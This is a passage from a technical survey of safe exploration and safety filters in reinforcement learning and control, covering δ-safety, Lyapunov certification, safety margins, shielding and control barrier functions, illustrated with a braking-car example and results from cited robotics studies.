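A rover that drives into a crater may be undamaged and standing still. If the failure set contains only damage, the rover is in a recoverable state, even though its mission is over if it cannot climb out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on avoiding this kind of loss. It starts from *ergodicity*, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other. Real machines rarely have this property, though theorists often assume it. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again.

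Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require only a way back to one home state, which is weaker than the version in the review by Gu and colleagues. Let T be the moment at which somebody recalls the agent. An exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

probability of reaching home from the state at time T ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. The same return policy has to work in all the surroundings the agent considers possible. In one example, the way back leads through either an upper or a lower state, with equal probability. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which state it goes through, so the outward trip is unsafe.

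Another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples challenges the idea of a safe set. Two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One meets a safety level of 0.8, while the other repeats a risky action until it is certain to end in a state with no exit. They conclude that only policies, not states or actions, can be safe. This seems too strong for a recoverable set with bounded disturbances, where safety depends on the worst case, which is the same at every visit. The objection holds when safety is a matter of probability, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not a hundred times. A safe set can still describe such a problem if the state also records how much risk the agent has already taken and what it has learned.

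Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced δ-safety with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average of the models the agent considers possible and subtracts a penalty for each move with an uncertain outcome.

They tested the method on a simulated rover in a real Martian landscape of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. With an ordinary exploration program, it soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that program, the method learned more than twice as much about the terrain with δ = 0.98, and about eleven times as much with δ = 0.7, measured by the drop in uncertainty. Requiring a guaranteed return (δ = 1) kept the rover from exploring. The safety requirement made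 exploration more productive here because a rover can't learn any more about the terrain once it is stuck.

The ability to return says nothing about dangers on the way home. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added this requirement in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It assumes that the agent knows where each move leads but doesn't know which states are dangerous. A number r(s) measures how safe state s is, and it must stay above a threshold h. The agent starts in a small set S of states that it knows to be safe, and may add a state s only if

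- a state s′ in S shows that s is safe, because r(s′) − ε − L·dist(s, s′) ≥ h,
- the agent can reach s from S in one step, and
- it can get back from s to S by passing only through states that meet the first condition.

Here ε is the measurement accuracy and L limits how quickly r can change from place to place. If a rover measures r as 3 above the threshold, with ε = 0.5 and L = 1 per metre, the first condition holds for every place within 2.5 metres. The algorithm repeats these steps until the set stops growing.

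The parking car has a reverse gear, so if it can stop before the wall, it can also back up to its spot. Requiring the ability to return therefore rules out no additional states.

### Learning without leaving the region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used stability to let a program improve its own controller without failing. They count leaving the region of attraction as failure. The program starts with an approximate model of the dynamics, a Lyapunov function and a policy that is stable near the equilibrium. It then repeats the following steps.

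1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model predicts the next state for each state and action and gives an error margin, which is small near existing data and large elsewhere.
2. From the prediction and its margin, it computes the highest plausible value of W after the next step.
3. It checks on a grid of states that even this highest value lies below the present W. The drop must be large enough to cover the states between grid points. If the change in W can vary by at most 3 per unit of distance and no state is further than 0.01 from a grid point, the required drop is 0.03.
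4. It adjusts the policy and finds the largest level set in which every grid point passes.
5. Among the actions that are sure to keep the system in that level set, it tries the one with the most uncertain outcome and adds the result to its data.

Each measurement narrows the error margins nearby, so more grid points pass and the level set can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a chosen high probability, the estimated region always lies within the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the system out of it. The program never needs data from outside the region, because it can use the model's error margins and the limits on how fast the dynamics can change to evaluate states slightly beyond those it has visited.

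The method's test used a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The motor was too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too gently and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, a neural network policy had a much larger certified region, which lay within the true stable region, and balanced the pendulum far better. The pendulum never fell during training.

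The theorem's guaranteed error margins turned out to be very wide, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used a margin of two standard deviations in their experiment. This makes the check reliable for each state separately but not for all states at once. The pendulum they tested has only two state variables, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the safety value function. The theory assumes that a Lyapunov function is given. For the experiment, they used the expected future cost from reinforcement learning, which falls at each step by that step's cost.

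### Certified neural controllers in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods learn the Lyapunov function W together with the controller, using a neural network for each. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then fit a Lyapunov function to it, and finally train both together. During training, a search program looks for states where W does not decrease and adds them to the training data. When the search finds no more such states, a separate verifier tries to prove that W decreases at every state in the region. If the proof fails, training continues with the states where it failed.

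The choice of training states matters because the region of attraction may fill only a tiny part of the space. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), it took up less than 1 per cent of the training region for a cart that balances a pole. The paper trains the network towards a Lyapunov function that adds up the distance from the equilibrium over the whole future trajectory and rescales the total to the range from 0 to 1. If the system never settles, the total is infinite and the function equals 1. The boundary of the region of attraction is therefore where the function reaches 1, so the program can pick training states on both sides of it. For the cart, the certified region was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one.

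Proof becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

| Work | System | State variables | Result | Time for the main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | pendulum and other small systems | 2 | proof of convergence to a small neighbourhood | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | cart with pole | 4 | proof of convergence to a small neighbourhood | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | proof that one level set is invariant | 58 hours |
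| Li and colleagues | quadrotor in full 3D | 12 | over a million simulated flights, all converged | – |
| Wei and colleagues | quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | proof of decrease under disturbances | 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | robot arm | 8 | proof of decrease under disturbances | 9.5 hours |

For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues' proof that W decreases covers only a very thin band along the boundary of the level set. This is enough to prove invariance, since the quadrotor would have to cross the band to leave the set, but it doesn't prove that the quadrotor settles. Their only support for that is a search that found no counterexample. The simulated flights in 3D are even weaker evidence, because any finite sample can miss a small region of bad starting states.

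Wei and colleagues took minutes to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases for a six-variable quadrotor. They limit how sharply their networks can bend, so the verifier can check larger blocks of states at once. For their largest systems, they used two-layer networks as the Lyapunov functions. The proof times are not directly comparable because the networks and regions differ. Within a year, though, formal proofs had gone from systems with four variables to systems with eight.

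A neural Lyapunov function is not always better than a simple formula. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several types of network with a quadratic function, like W for the parking car. On a pendulum, the best type of network certified an average area of 821 in the plane of angle and angular speed, against 324 for the quadratic function. For the vehicle on its circle, the quadratic function did better, with 56 against 24. The pendulum was also a mild test, because its motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontally, whereas the motor in the 2017 experiment could not bring back a pendulum that had tipped too far.

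The proof behind a "certified" set may also have small gaps. The decrease shrinks towards zero near the equilibrium, and for the car it is only about one millionth at a distance of 1 millimetre. Numerical programs cannot reliably distinguish such a small value from zero, so many leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accept tiny violations. Li and colleagues deal with this by proving that the system enters a small level set around the equilibrium and stays there.

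Cao and colleagues measured how much such concessions matter. Five existing methods, which produce both Lyapunov functions and safety certificates, solved 19 of 51 problems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those solutions passed when the researchers allowed no exceptions. The researchers' own system, in which a language model proposes a formula and solvers or a proof assistant check it, solved 40 of the 51 under the strict conditions.

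Even a strict proof applies only to the dynamics in the model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for a quadrotor whose dynamics are modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the usual equations. This makes the problem easier for the verifiers, but a proof of stability for that network does not guarantee that a real quadrotor is stable unless someone also bounds the difference between the network and the real dynamics.

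## What separates truly safe states from marginally safe ones?

Real brakes respond late, wear down and meet wet roads, so a state can be recoverable in the model and still end in a crash. People often call such a state "marginally safe". The term is informal, and it can cover three different situations:

- The state looks safe but is doomed.
- The state is recoverable, but only if almost nothing goes wrong.
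- Nobody knows the system well enough to tell whether the state is recoverable.

"Marginally safe" is unrelated to "marginally stable", which describes a system that neither settles at its equilibrium nor moves away from it. If the parking controller applied u = p instead of u = p + 2v, the car would be marginally stable, swinging back and forth across its spot forever. But if it swings only a metre to either side, it always stays at least 4 metres from the wall.

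### Doomed states are simply unsafe

In a marginally safe state, careful driving should still help avoid a crash. The term doesn't fit a state where a crash is already unavoidable and care can at most soften the impact. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides states into unsafe, irrecoverable and indefinitely safe ones, with no class in between.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns against checking only whether the system has failed yet. Looking ahead helps only if the controller looks far enough. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* calls a state k-irrecoverable if the system is certain to fail within k steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car at 8 metres and 10 m/s will hit the wall within 12 steps. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the crash will be worse, but with full braking it happens only after two seconds, or 20 steps. A check that looks 12 steps ahead would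 therefore pass the faster car as safe.

### The car with late and weak brakes

Recoverable states differ in how much error they leave room for. Let E be the set of errors that the controller has to withstand, such as a delay of up to 0.1 seconds and a loss of up to half the normal braking strength. A state is *truly safe* with respect to E if some policy keeps the system out of the failure set whichever of these errors occur. It is *marginally safe* if it is recoverable in the nominal model but no policy can withstand all the errors in E.

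If the brakes respond after a delay τ and then deliver only a′, the car needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a′).

At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop under full braking, so from 8 metres away it hits the wall even with perfect brakes. From 10.5 metres it can stop in theory, but a braking delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1 metre to the stopping distance, and the car hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. From 25 metres, it can stop even with the same delay and half-strength brakes, because it travels 1 metre before the brakes respond and 20 metres while they act, leaving 4 metres.

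The band of marginally safe states widens quickly with speed:

| Speed | Recoverable from | Truly safe from | Width of the marginal band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 1 m | 0.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5.5 m | 3 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 21 m | 11 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 82 m | 42 m |

"Truly safe" is slightly too strong a term, because the classification depends on E. If the brakes kept only 40 per cent of their strength, the car at 25 metres would need 26 metres to stop and would crash. The policy can also use up the margin. If the driver coasts for half a second from 25 metres, the car is at 20 metres and only marginally safe, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

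### How engineers set a margin

One way is to include the errors in the calculation as worst-case disturbances, like the slope that cancels part of the braking. The margin then changes with speed, as in the table, but someone has to choose the range of disturbances beforehand.

Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, start with a finished controller and calculate how large a disturbance it can take. Their method divides the state space into cells and computes, for each cell and action, the largest ε such that the next state could be shifted by ε in every coordinate and still land in the safe set. With one-second steps, full braking takes the car from 25 metres and 10 m/s to 17.5 metres and 5 m/s. It could end that step 5.8 metres closer and 5.8 m/s faster and still be recoverable, so ε is 5.8. If it starts at 10.5 metres and the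 same speed, ε is only about 0.25. Each margin covers a single step. A disturbance that uses all of it puts the car on the boundary, where the next margin is zero, so the disturbance has to stay below the local margin at every state the car visits.

Another way is to require the safety value function V to satisfy V ≥ m for some m > 0, instead of V ≥ 0. This is easy to apply to any value function already computed or learned, but one threshold rarely suits all states. For the car at 10 m/s, the right threshold is 11 metres, the width of the marginal band at that speed. The same threshold is 31 metres too small at 20 m/s, and at 2 m/s it keeps the car more than 10 metres further from the wall than necessary.

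Engineers can also tighten the constraint, for instance by counting everything within 2 metres of the wall as failure. For the exact safety value function V, this is the same as applying a threshold of 2, because subtracting 2 from the clearance l at every state also subtracts 2 from its minimum along every trajectory, and therefore from V. The two methods differ when the function's values are not on the same scale as the clearance, as is the case for many learned functions.

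A tolerance can also loosen a constraint. Some controllers allow small violations but penalise them, so that the optimisation always has a solution and the controller can keep running. This reduces the safety margin.

### Counting the actions that avoid failure

The margins described so far measure a state's distance from the boundary. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) instead scores each state by the volume of *viable* actions, those that lead to another recoverable state. A low score means the controller has to act precisely.

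One example is a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity gets stronger as the ship descends. At each step it can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. The lowest of its five states is a crash, and from the state above that, the ship can't avoid crashing. In the next state up, only one of the three actions avoids a crash, so that state's score is 1. The ship can stay there forever but can't climb back up.

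If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its controller chooses a braking rate from 0 to 5 m/s² every 0.1 seconds, then at 10.5 metres it has to brake with at least 2.5 m/s², so about half of the range is viable. At 11 metres, every action is viable. At exactly 10 metres, only full braking works. The score there is 0 because a single point has no volume, even though the state is recoverable.

| Measure of margin at 10 m/s | 10.5 m | 11 m | 25 m |
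|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value V | 0.5 m | 1 m | 15 m |
| Longest delay before full braking | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Weakest sufficient brakes, without delay | 95% | 91% | 40% |
| Score of Heim and colleagues | 2.5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The cars at 11 and 25 metres get the same score, although the first needs almost perfect brakes and the second needs less than half their strength. The score detects states in which one bad action is fatal, but not states in which a lasting fault, such as weak brakes, would be fatal.

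A system can't always keep its score above a chosen level indefinitely, although Heim and colleagues also write that it can. Suppose a state has three viable actions, and all of them lead to a state with only one. The score drops from 3 to 1 whichever viable action the controller takes, because the score counts actions that avoid failure, whether or not they preserve the score.

The score is useful because a program can learn it without a model. The program tries an action and records the estimated score of the next state, or zero after a crash. Only the zeros are known for certain, and they spread backwards to states where a crash is unavoidable and to the actions that lead there. A Gaussian process estimates the scores of untried states and actions. The program uses an optimistic estimate to compute scores, so that it doesn't rule out good actions too early, and a cautious one to choose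 its actions. In simulation, it came close to the true viable set after 250 samples for a continuous version of the spaceship and after 500 for a simple running robot. It failed in 8 per cent of the samples in both cases. Heim and colleagues recommend the method only for machines whose failures are "costly but not critical".

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the score that drops at the next step by counting options over the whole future. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A policy that never fails can choose only among viable actions, so in a state with n of them its entropy is at most ln n. If training rewards entropy at every future step, the policy tends to avoid states where few viable actions remain. The weight on entropy, called the temperature, sets how far the policy stays from those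 states.

In one test, a simulated pendulum earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor could not hold it. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random errors in the motor commands. The evidence is empirical, with no proof that a given temperature protects against a given error, and it covers only errors in the actions, not weaker motors or late measurements. The penalty for failure has to grow with the temperature, or the reward for varied actions eventually outweighs it and the policy becomes less safe.

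### When present knowledge cannot settle the matter

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall at 10 m/s, and the driver doesn't know whether the road is dry or wet. The car needs 10 metres to stop on a dry road and 20 on a wet one, where braking is half as strong. The state is therefore recoverable if the road is dry and doomed if it is wet, and the driver could find out which by measuring the road. By contrast, a car at the same speed 10.5 metres from the wall, on a road known to be dry, has only half a metre to spare, and further measurement would not make its brakes respond sooner.

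An engineer can account for missing knowledge by enlarging the error set E. The state at 12 metres then counts as marginally safe until more data make E smaller. Eisele and colleagues take a similar approach. Their safety filter, a component that replaces dangerous actions, learns to avoid both failures and regions where several learned models disagree about what happens next. The filter therefore avoids both dangerous and unexplored states, some of which turn out to be usable as data come in.

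Sometimes the controller knows too little for any method to work. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove this for systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the controller knows the effect g of its actions but not the drift f, the motion that occurs without them. A function φ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If the controller has seen only the present state, no policy can guarantee that the system will never leave the set.

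The proof is short. Put the system in a state x₀ on the boundary, and let the controller choose any action u₀. Among the systems that the controller cannot rule out is one with the drift

f(x₀) = −∇φ(x₀) − g(x₀)u₀.

This drift cancels the effect of the action and pushes the state straight out of the set, so φ falls at the rate |∇φ(x₀)|². Such a system exists for every action, and a single observation of the state doesn't distinguish it from a harmless system.

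Any history, however brief, changes the result, because the controller can then measure how fast the state was moving under its last action and calculate how much to change that action. Ray and colleagues simulated a system with dx/dt = 1.5x + u, which had to stay between −0.2 and 0.2 and started at 0.1999. Its usual controller, u = −x, let x grow by about 0.1 per second, so an extra push of slightly more than 0.1 in the other direction is enough to reverse this growth. Their method kept the system within these limits from the start, while five other adaptive methods needed more samples before they acted safely.

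The positive result holds only if the controls can push every state variable directly. A car's brakes directly change its speed but not its distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the braking car. It also doesn't cover the vehicle in Ray and colleagues' own larger simulation, which has four state variables but only one control, the steering angle. The method's correcting actions may also be larger than real actuators allow. Ray and colleagues therefore start the correction when φ falls to a positive threshold, before the system reaches the boundary, so that a weaker action may be enough.

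The impossibility proof places the system on the boundary. If the system is further inside, the controller has time to take a second measurement, but it can work out how much time only if it knows an upper limit on the unknown drift.

### Doomed states and margins in a racing simulation

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage et al., 2026) measures how common doomed states are for a fast vehicle and tests a margin against them. It uses only simulations of a small race car, modelled with six state variables, limited tyre grip and a delayed motor.

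Vamsi and colleagues first sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle. From each state, they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres using dynamics learned by a neural network. Eighteen of these combined three strengths of braking with six ways of steering, and four were swerves at full throttle. They labelled a state safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear of the obstacle for 1.5 seconds, whereas a geometric label requires only that the car be outside the obstacle.

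This test classed 2.60 per cent of the geometrically safe states as doomed. The share rose from 0.34 per cent below 1 m/s to 4.37 per cent above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the unsafe region reached about 1.5 metres beyond the obstacle on the side the car approached from. These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the states, so they don't measure how much of its driving time a car spends in doomed states.

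"Doomed" also means only that none of the 22 manoeuvres worked. The doomed share was 6.53 per cent with one manoeuvre and 2.61 per cent with eighteen, so more manoeuvres of the same kind would probably rescue few other states. Lengthening the simulation beyond half a second made no difference. Vamsi and colleagues explain that every manoeuvre has stopped the car by then, but that is hard to reconcile with the full-throttle swerves.

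A second network then learned to predict the labels on a scale from −1 to 1. Its output serves as a control barrier function, from which a safety filter works out which commands are acceptable. Because the network makes mistakes, the filter requires a value of at least η instead of 0. Vamsi and colleagues chose η from the false-safe rate, the share of unsafe test states that the network accepts:

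| Margin η | False-safe rate, obstacles | False-safe rate, wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They used a margin of 0.2, the smallest they had tried that gave no false accepts. The true rate of false accepts could still be above zero. For example, if the test had included 3,000 unsafe states, finding no false accepts would be compatible with a true rate of 0.1 per cent. The margin also covers only the second network's errors, not the first's, because the labels came from the learned dynamics.

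In the racing test, the car drove along a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. A planner chose the car's commands, with or without the filter, on 200 layouts that the researchers had not used for tuning. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

| Target speed | System | Finished | Unsafe | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
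| 3.5 m/s | planner with filter | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | planner with filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |

At 4 m/s, the filter reduced the number of unsafe runs from 12 to 0. The drop is unlikely to be chance, though with no failures in 200 runs the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. A barrier that is correct for a model can still be dangerous if the model's dynamics are wrong. A filter that used a simpler vehicle model, without tyre slip or motor lag, did far worse than no filter, with 58 unsafe runs at 3.5 m/s and 70 at 4 m/s.

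The margin made no visible difference to the number of crashes. When Vamsi and colleagues set the margin, η, to 0 and repeated the 12 layouts on which the planner had failed, all 12 runs were still safe, though the car came closer to the boundary, with a lowest barrier value of 0.20 instead of 0.29. Twelve runs are too few to detect a rare failure. The researchers also did not race the car using the same filter with geometric labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising doomed states.

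They also tested errors that the margin was not designed for. With 15 per cent less grip than in training, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 layouts and the filtered car on none. With 30 per cent less, the planner was unsafe on 7 and the filtered car on 1. The filter may relax its barrier constraints, subject to a penalty, and it did so on about 1 per cent of the steps with reduced grip, compared with 0.16 per cent under normal conditions. At 6 m/s the method failed. The front tyres had no grip left, more steering had the opposite effect on the wall barrier, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

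### What a margin costs

A larger safety margin leaves fewer usable states. If fog limits the driver's view to 20 metres, a car with perfect brakes can travel at up to 14.1 m/s and still stop for whatever appears. If the car must be able to stop in time even with the delay and half-strength brakes, its top speed falls to 9.8 m/s.

The drawback for the race car was more stalled runs, which rose from 20 to 31 at 4 m/s. Some runs that would have ended in a crash seem to have ended in front of an obstacle instead. On a simpler benchmark, the filtered system reached its goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 89 per cent for a competing system that learned its controller and safety function together. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the competing system stayed within its actuator limits in only 53 per cent of runs.

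Caution can also keep a robot from doing its task. Massiani and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to hop forward. Higher temperatures made it more resistant to errors in its commands but slowed it down, and in some cases it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Similarly, Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover stopped exploring when it needed a guaranteed way home.

A large enough margin rules out every way of doing the task. With a threshold of V ≥ 6 metres, the car may not occupy a parking spot 5 metres from the wall, even with its engine off. The safe set itself can also vanish. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (2015) studies systems that a limited control has to keep within a region despite limited disturbances, and notes that no safe set exists for some combinations of the two limits. The braking car's safe set shrinks abruptly as the assumed disturbance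 approaches the car's braking limit of 5 m/s². If the disturbance cancels 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and if it cancels 4.9, the car needs 500. If it cancels all 5, every moving car hits the wall, whatever distance it starts from.

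## How does a cautious policy keep a system inside its safe set?

A cautious policy takes an action only if a trusted fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. The fallback, or *backup policy*, is usually simple, such as a car braking fully, a drone hovering, or a running robot slowing to a stop. The main policy can then be anything, even an unverified neural network, because safety depends only on the fallback and on the check that it still works. A *safety filter* makes this check and changes any action that fails it.

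### Why the fallback keeps working

Let π_b be the backup policy and I a set that contains no failed states and that the system never leaves under π_b. For the car, π_b is full braking and I contains the states in which the car has stopped with d ≥ 0. The *backup set* is

K = {x : starting from x, π_b brings the system into I within N steps without entering F}.

A system that starts in K stays in K under the fallback policy π_b. If its current state x is in I, the system stays in I, which is part of K. Otherwise, it reaches I in k steps, where k is between 1 and N. After one step, it has k − 1 steps left on the same path, which avoids F, so the next state is also in K. The same argument then applies to that state.

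If the model is right, K contains only recoverable states, like the certified level set of the parking car, so it is an inner approximation of the recoverable set R. It may leave out states that only another manoeuvre could save, or from which the fallback needs more than N steps. If the car's fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², then at 10 m/s K starts at a distance of 20 metres, while R starts at 10 metres. With full braking but only ten steps of 0.1 seconds, K contains no state with a speed above 5 m/s.

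The cautious policy takes the proposed action u if f(x, u) lies in K, and otherwise takes π_b(x). In both cases the next state is in K, so a system that starts in K never fails.

### Switching at the last moment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turns this rule into an algorithm. At every step, the program simulates the proposed action and then up to N steps of the fallback. If the simulation reaches I safely, the robot takes the action. The computation per step grows only linearly with N, and if time runs out, the program can safely reject the action. It can also handle new obstacles, because it checks only the state ahead and not every possible state.

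Bastani splits the fallback into a policy that brings the robot to rest and one that holds it there. With only the second, the robot would be safe but could never leave its resting point. The first can be learned, and if it performs poorly, K shrinks but the robot stays safe. The guarantee assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics, but Goodall and Belardinelli argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) that it relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

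The older *simplex architecture* pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and decides when to switch by checking the present state instead of simulating the future. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a robot that keeps learning after deployment. The safe set is a level set of a quadratic function, like W for the parking car. When the function rises to a threshold somewhat below its value at the edge of the set, the verified controller takes over for a fixed number of steps. Both controllers run in parallel so that the safe action is ready when needed. This check takes less computation than a simulation, but such level sets can be very small, as in the parking car example.

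The fixed number of steps prevents rapid switching. Suppose the braking car is at 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, its driver always wants to coast, and a shield without this rule decides every 0.1 seconds whether to intervene. Coasting for one interval would use a metre, more than the half metre of margin, so the shield brakes fully. Full braking preserves that margin, and once the speed has fallen to 5 m/s, coasting for one interval uses exactly half a metre. The shield then returns control to the driver, the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, and full braking starts again.

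The fallback also doesn't take the task into account. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle may head towards it again as soon as the shield stops intervening. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore replaces the fallback's action with that of a planner, which looks for a high-reward route through states from which the fallback would still work. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, this raised the average return on one obstacle course from −1.8 to 20.2, although results varied widely between runs. Their own shield, which learns the dynamics, averaged 22.9. A method that only penalised violations averaged 34.2, but its final policy was never safe.

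In the hardest test, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables had to hop forward. Its fallback was a linear controller with a verified set so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot never fell and collected all 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it.

### Correcting the action gradually

A filter can also start earlier and do less. A *control barrier function* h is nonnegative exactly on the chosen safe set, and for each state in that set some permitted control input satisfies

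dh/dt = ∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −κh(x).

The gain κ sets how fast h may fall. The allowed rate shrinks as the system nears the boundary, where h cannot fall at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−κt), which never becomes negative, so the system stays in the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of κh.

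At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the permitted u closest to the proposed action, subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh.

For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on u, which makes this a *quadratic program*, a type of problem computers solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues mention similar programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and model cars.

For the braking car, let h be the safety value function, d − v²/(2a), and take κ = 1 per second. Since h changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a), the condition for a moving car becomes

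u ≥ a(1 − h/v).

At 15 metres and 10 m/s, h is 5 metres and the filter demands at least 2.5 m/s². If the driver already brakes at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At h = 0 it demands full braking. The table compares it with a late switch when the driver wants to coast at 10 m/s:

| Distance d | h | Braking, barrier filter | Braking, late switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
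| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | 4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

If the driver coasts from 15 metres, no margin is left after half a second with the late switch, while 3 metres are left with the barrier filter. A higher gain makes the filter act more like a late switch. With κ = 10 per second, the filter would start braking only 1 metre before the boundary at a speed of 10 m/s.

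Braking early makes the trip take longer. One metre from the wall, the car could travel at 3.2 m/s and still stop, but with κ = 1 the filter starts braking above 0.9 m/s. If the driver never brakes, the car approaches the wall more and more slowly.

### When no permitted action passes

The program has a solution only if some permitted action meets the condition. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) proves that the filtered command changes continuously with the state if such an action exists and some technical conditions hold. If h is chosen badly, the program can have no solution even in states where braking would keep the system safe.

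The obvious barrier for the car, h = d, gives the filter nothing to choose, because dh/dt = −v doesn't contain the braking command u. The condition only requires v ≤ κd. One fix is to turn this speed limit into a new barrier, d − v with κ = 1, which requires u ≥ 2v − d. At 6 metres and 6 m/s, that means braking at 6 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, although full braking would stop the car within 3.6 metres. The new set also contains a doomed state, the car at 12 metres and 12 m/s. Ames and colleagues warn that their own construction for such cases may fail when the control input has limits, and in 2016 they called the design of barriers under these limits an open question.

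One way to keep the system inside its safe set is to build the barrier from a backup policy that already respects the limits. For each state, a program simulates this policy and records the smallest clearance along the way and whether the system ends up in I. For the car under full braking, this gives d − v²/(2a), the barrier used above. Such a barrier is never larger than the safety value function V, because V is computed for the best policy, which does at least as well as the backup policy.

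Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this loss by using several backup policies and training a neural network as another. A state counts as safe if at least one backup policy succeeds in simulation, so an untrained network adds no safe states at first but doesn't remove any. As the network improves, the region that the system may explore grows. The method needs a model of the dynamics to simulate the backup policies. Rabiee and Safari demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum.

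Even a feasible filter can leave the system stuck. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction heads straight for a goal behind a long flat wall. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it. Directly opposite the goal, nothing is left of the command, so the robot stops there for good and slides back if pushed sideways. The robot can also stall at a round pillar, but there a slight push is enough to send it round. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) cites two papers on these undesired equilibria. The filter keeps the robot safe in all of these cases, but it corrects one command at a time and plans no detour, so the main policy still has to find a way round.

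Ames and colleagues handle a related conflict by making safety the only hard constraint. Their optimization problem also includes a performance goal, such as driving at a set speed, but the controller can miss that goal at a penalty. When a car with adaptive cruise control comes up behind a slower vehicle, the problem therefore still has a solution, and the car slows down. The race-car filter of Vamsi and colleagues, by contrast, could relax the barrier.

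### Late and gradual filters compared

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety filters in the racing simulator *Assetto Corsa*. Both use the same neural network, trained to estimate the safety value of each state and action. One filter overrides the driver completely when the value reaches zero. The other, called human-centred, picks the command closest to the driver's that keeps the value after the next step at or above a fixed share of the present value. This is a discrete-time barrier condition with the safety value as the barrier function, and the filter can apply it without a model of the car.

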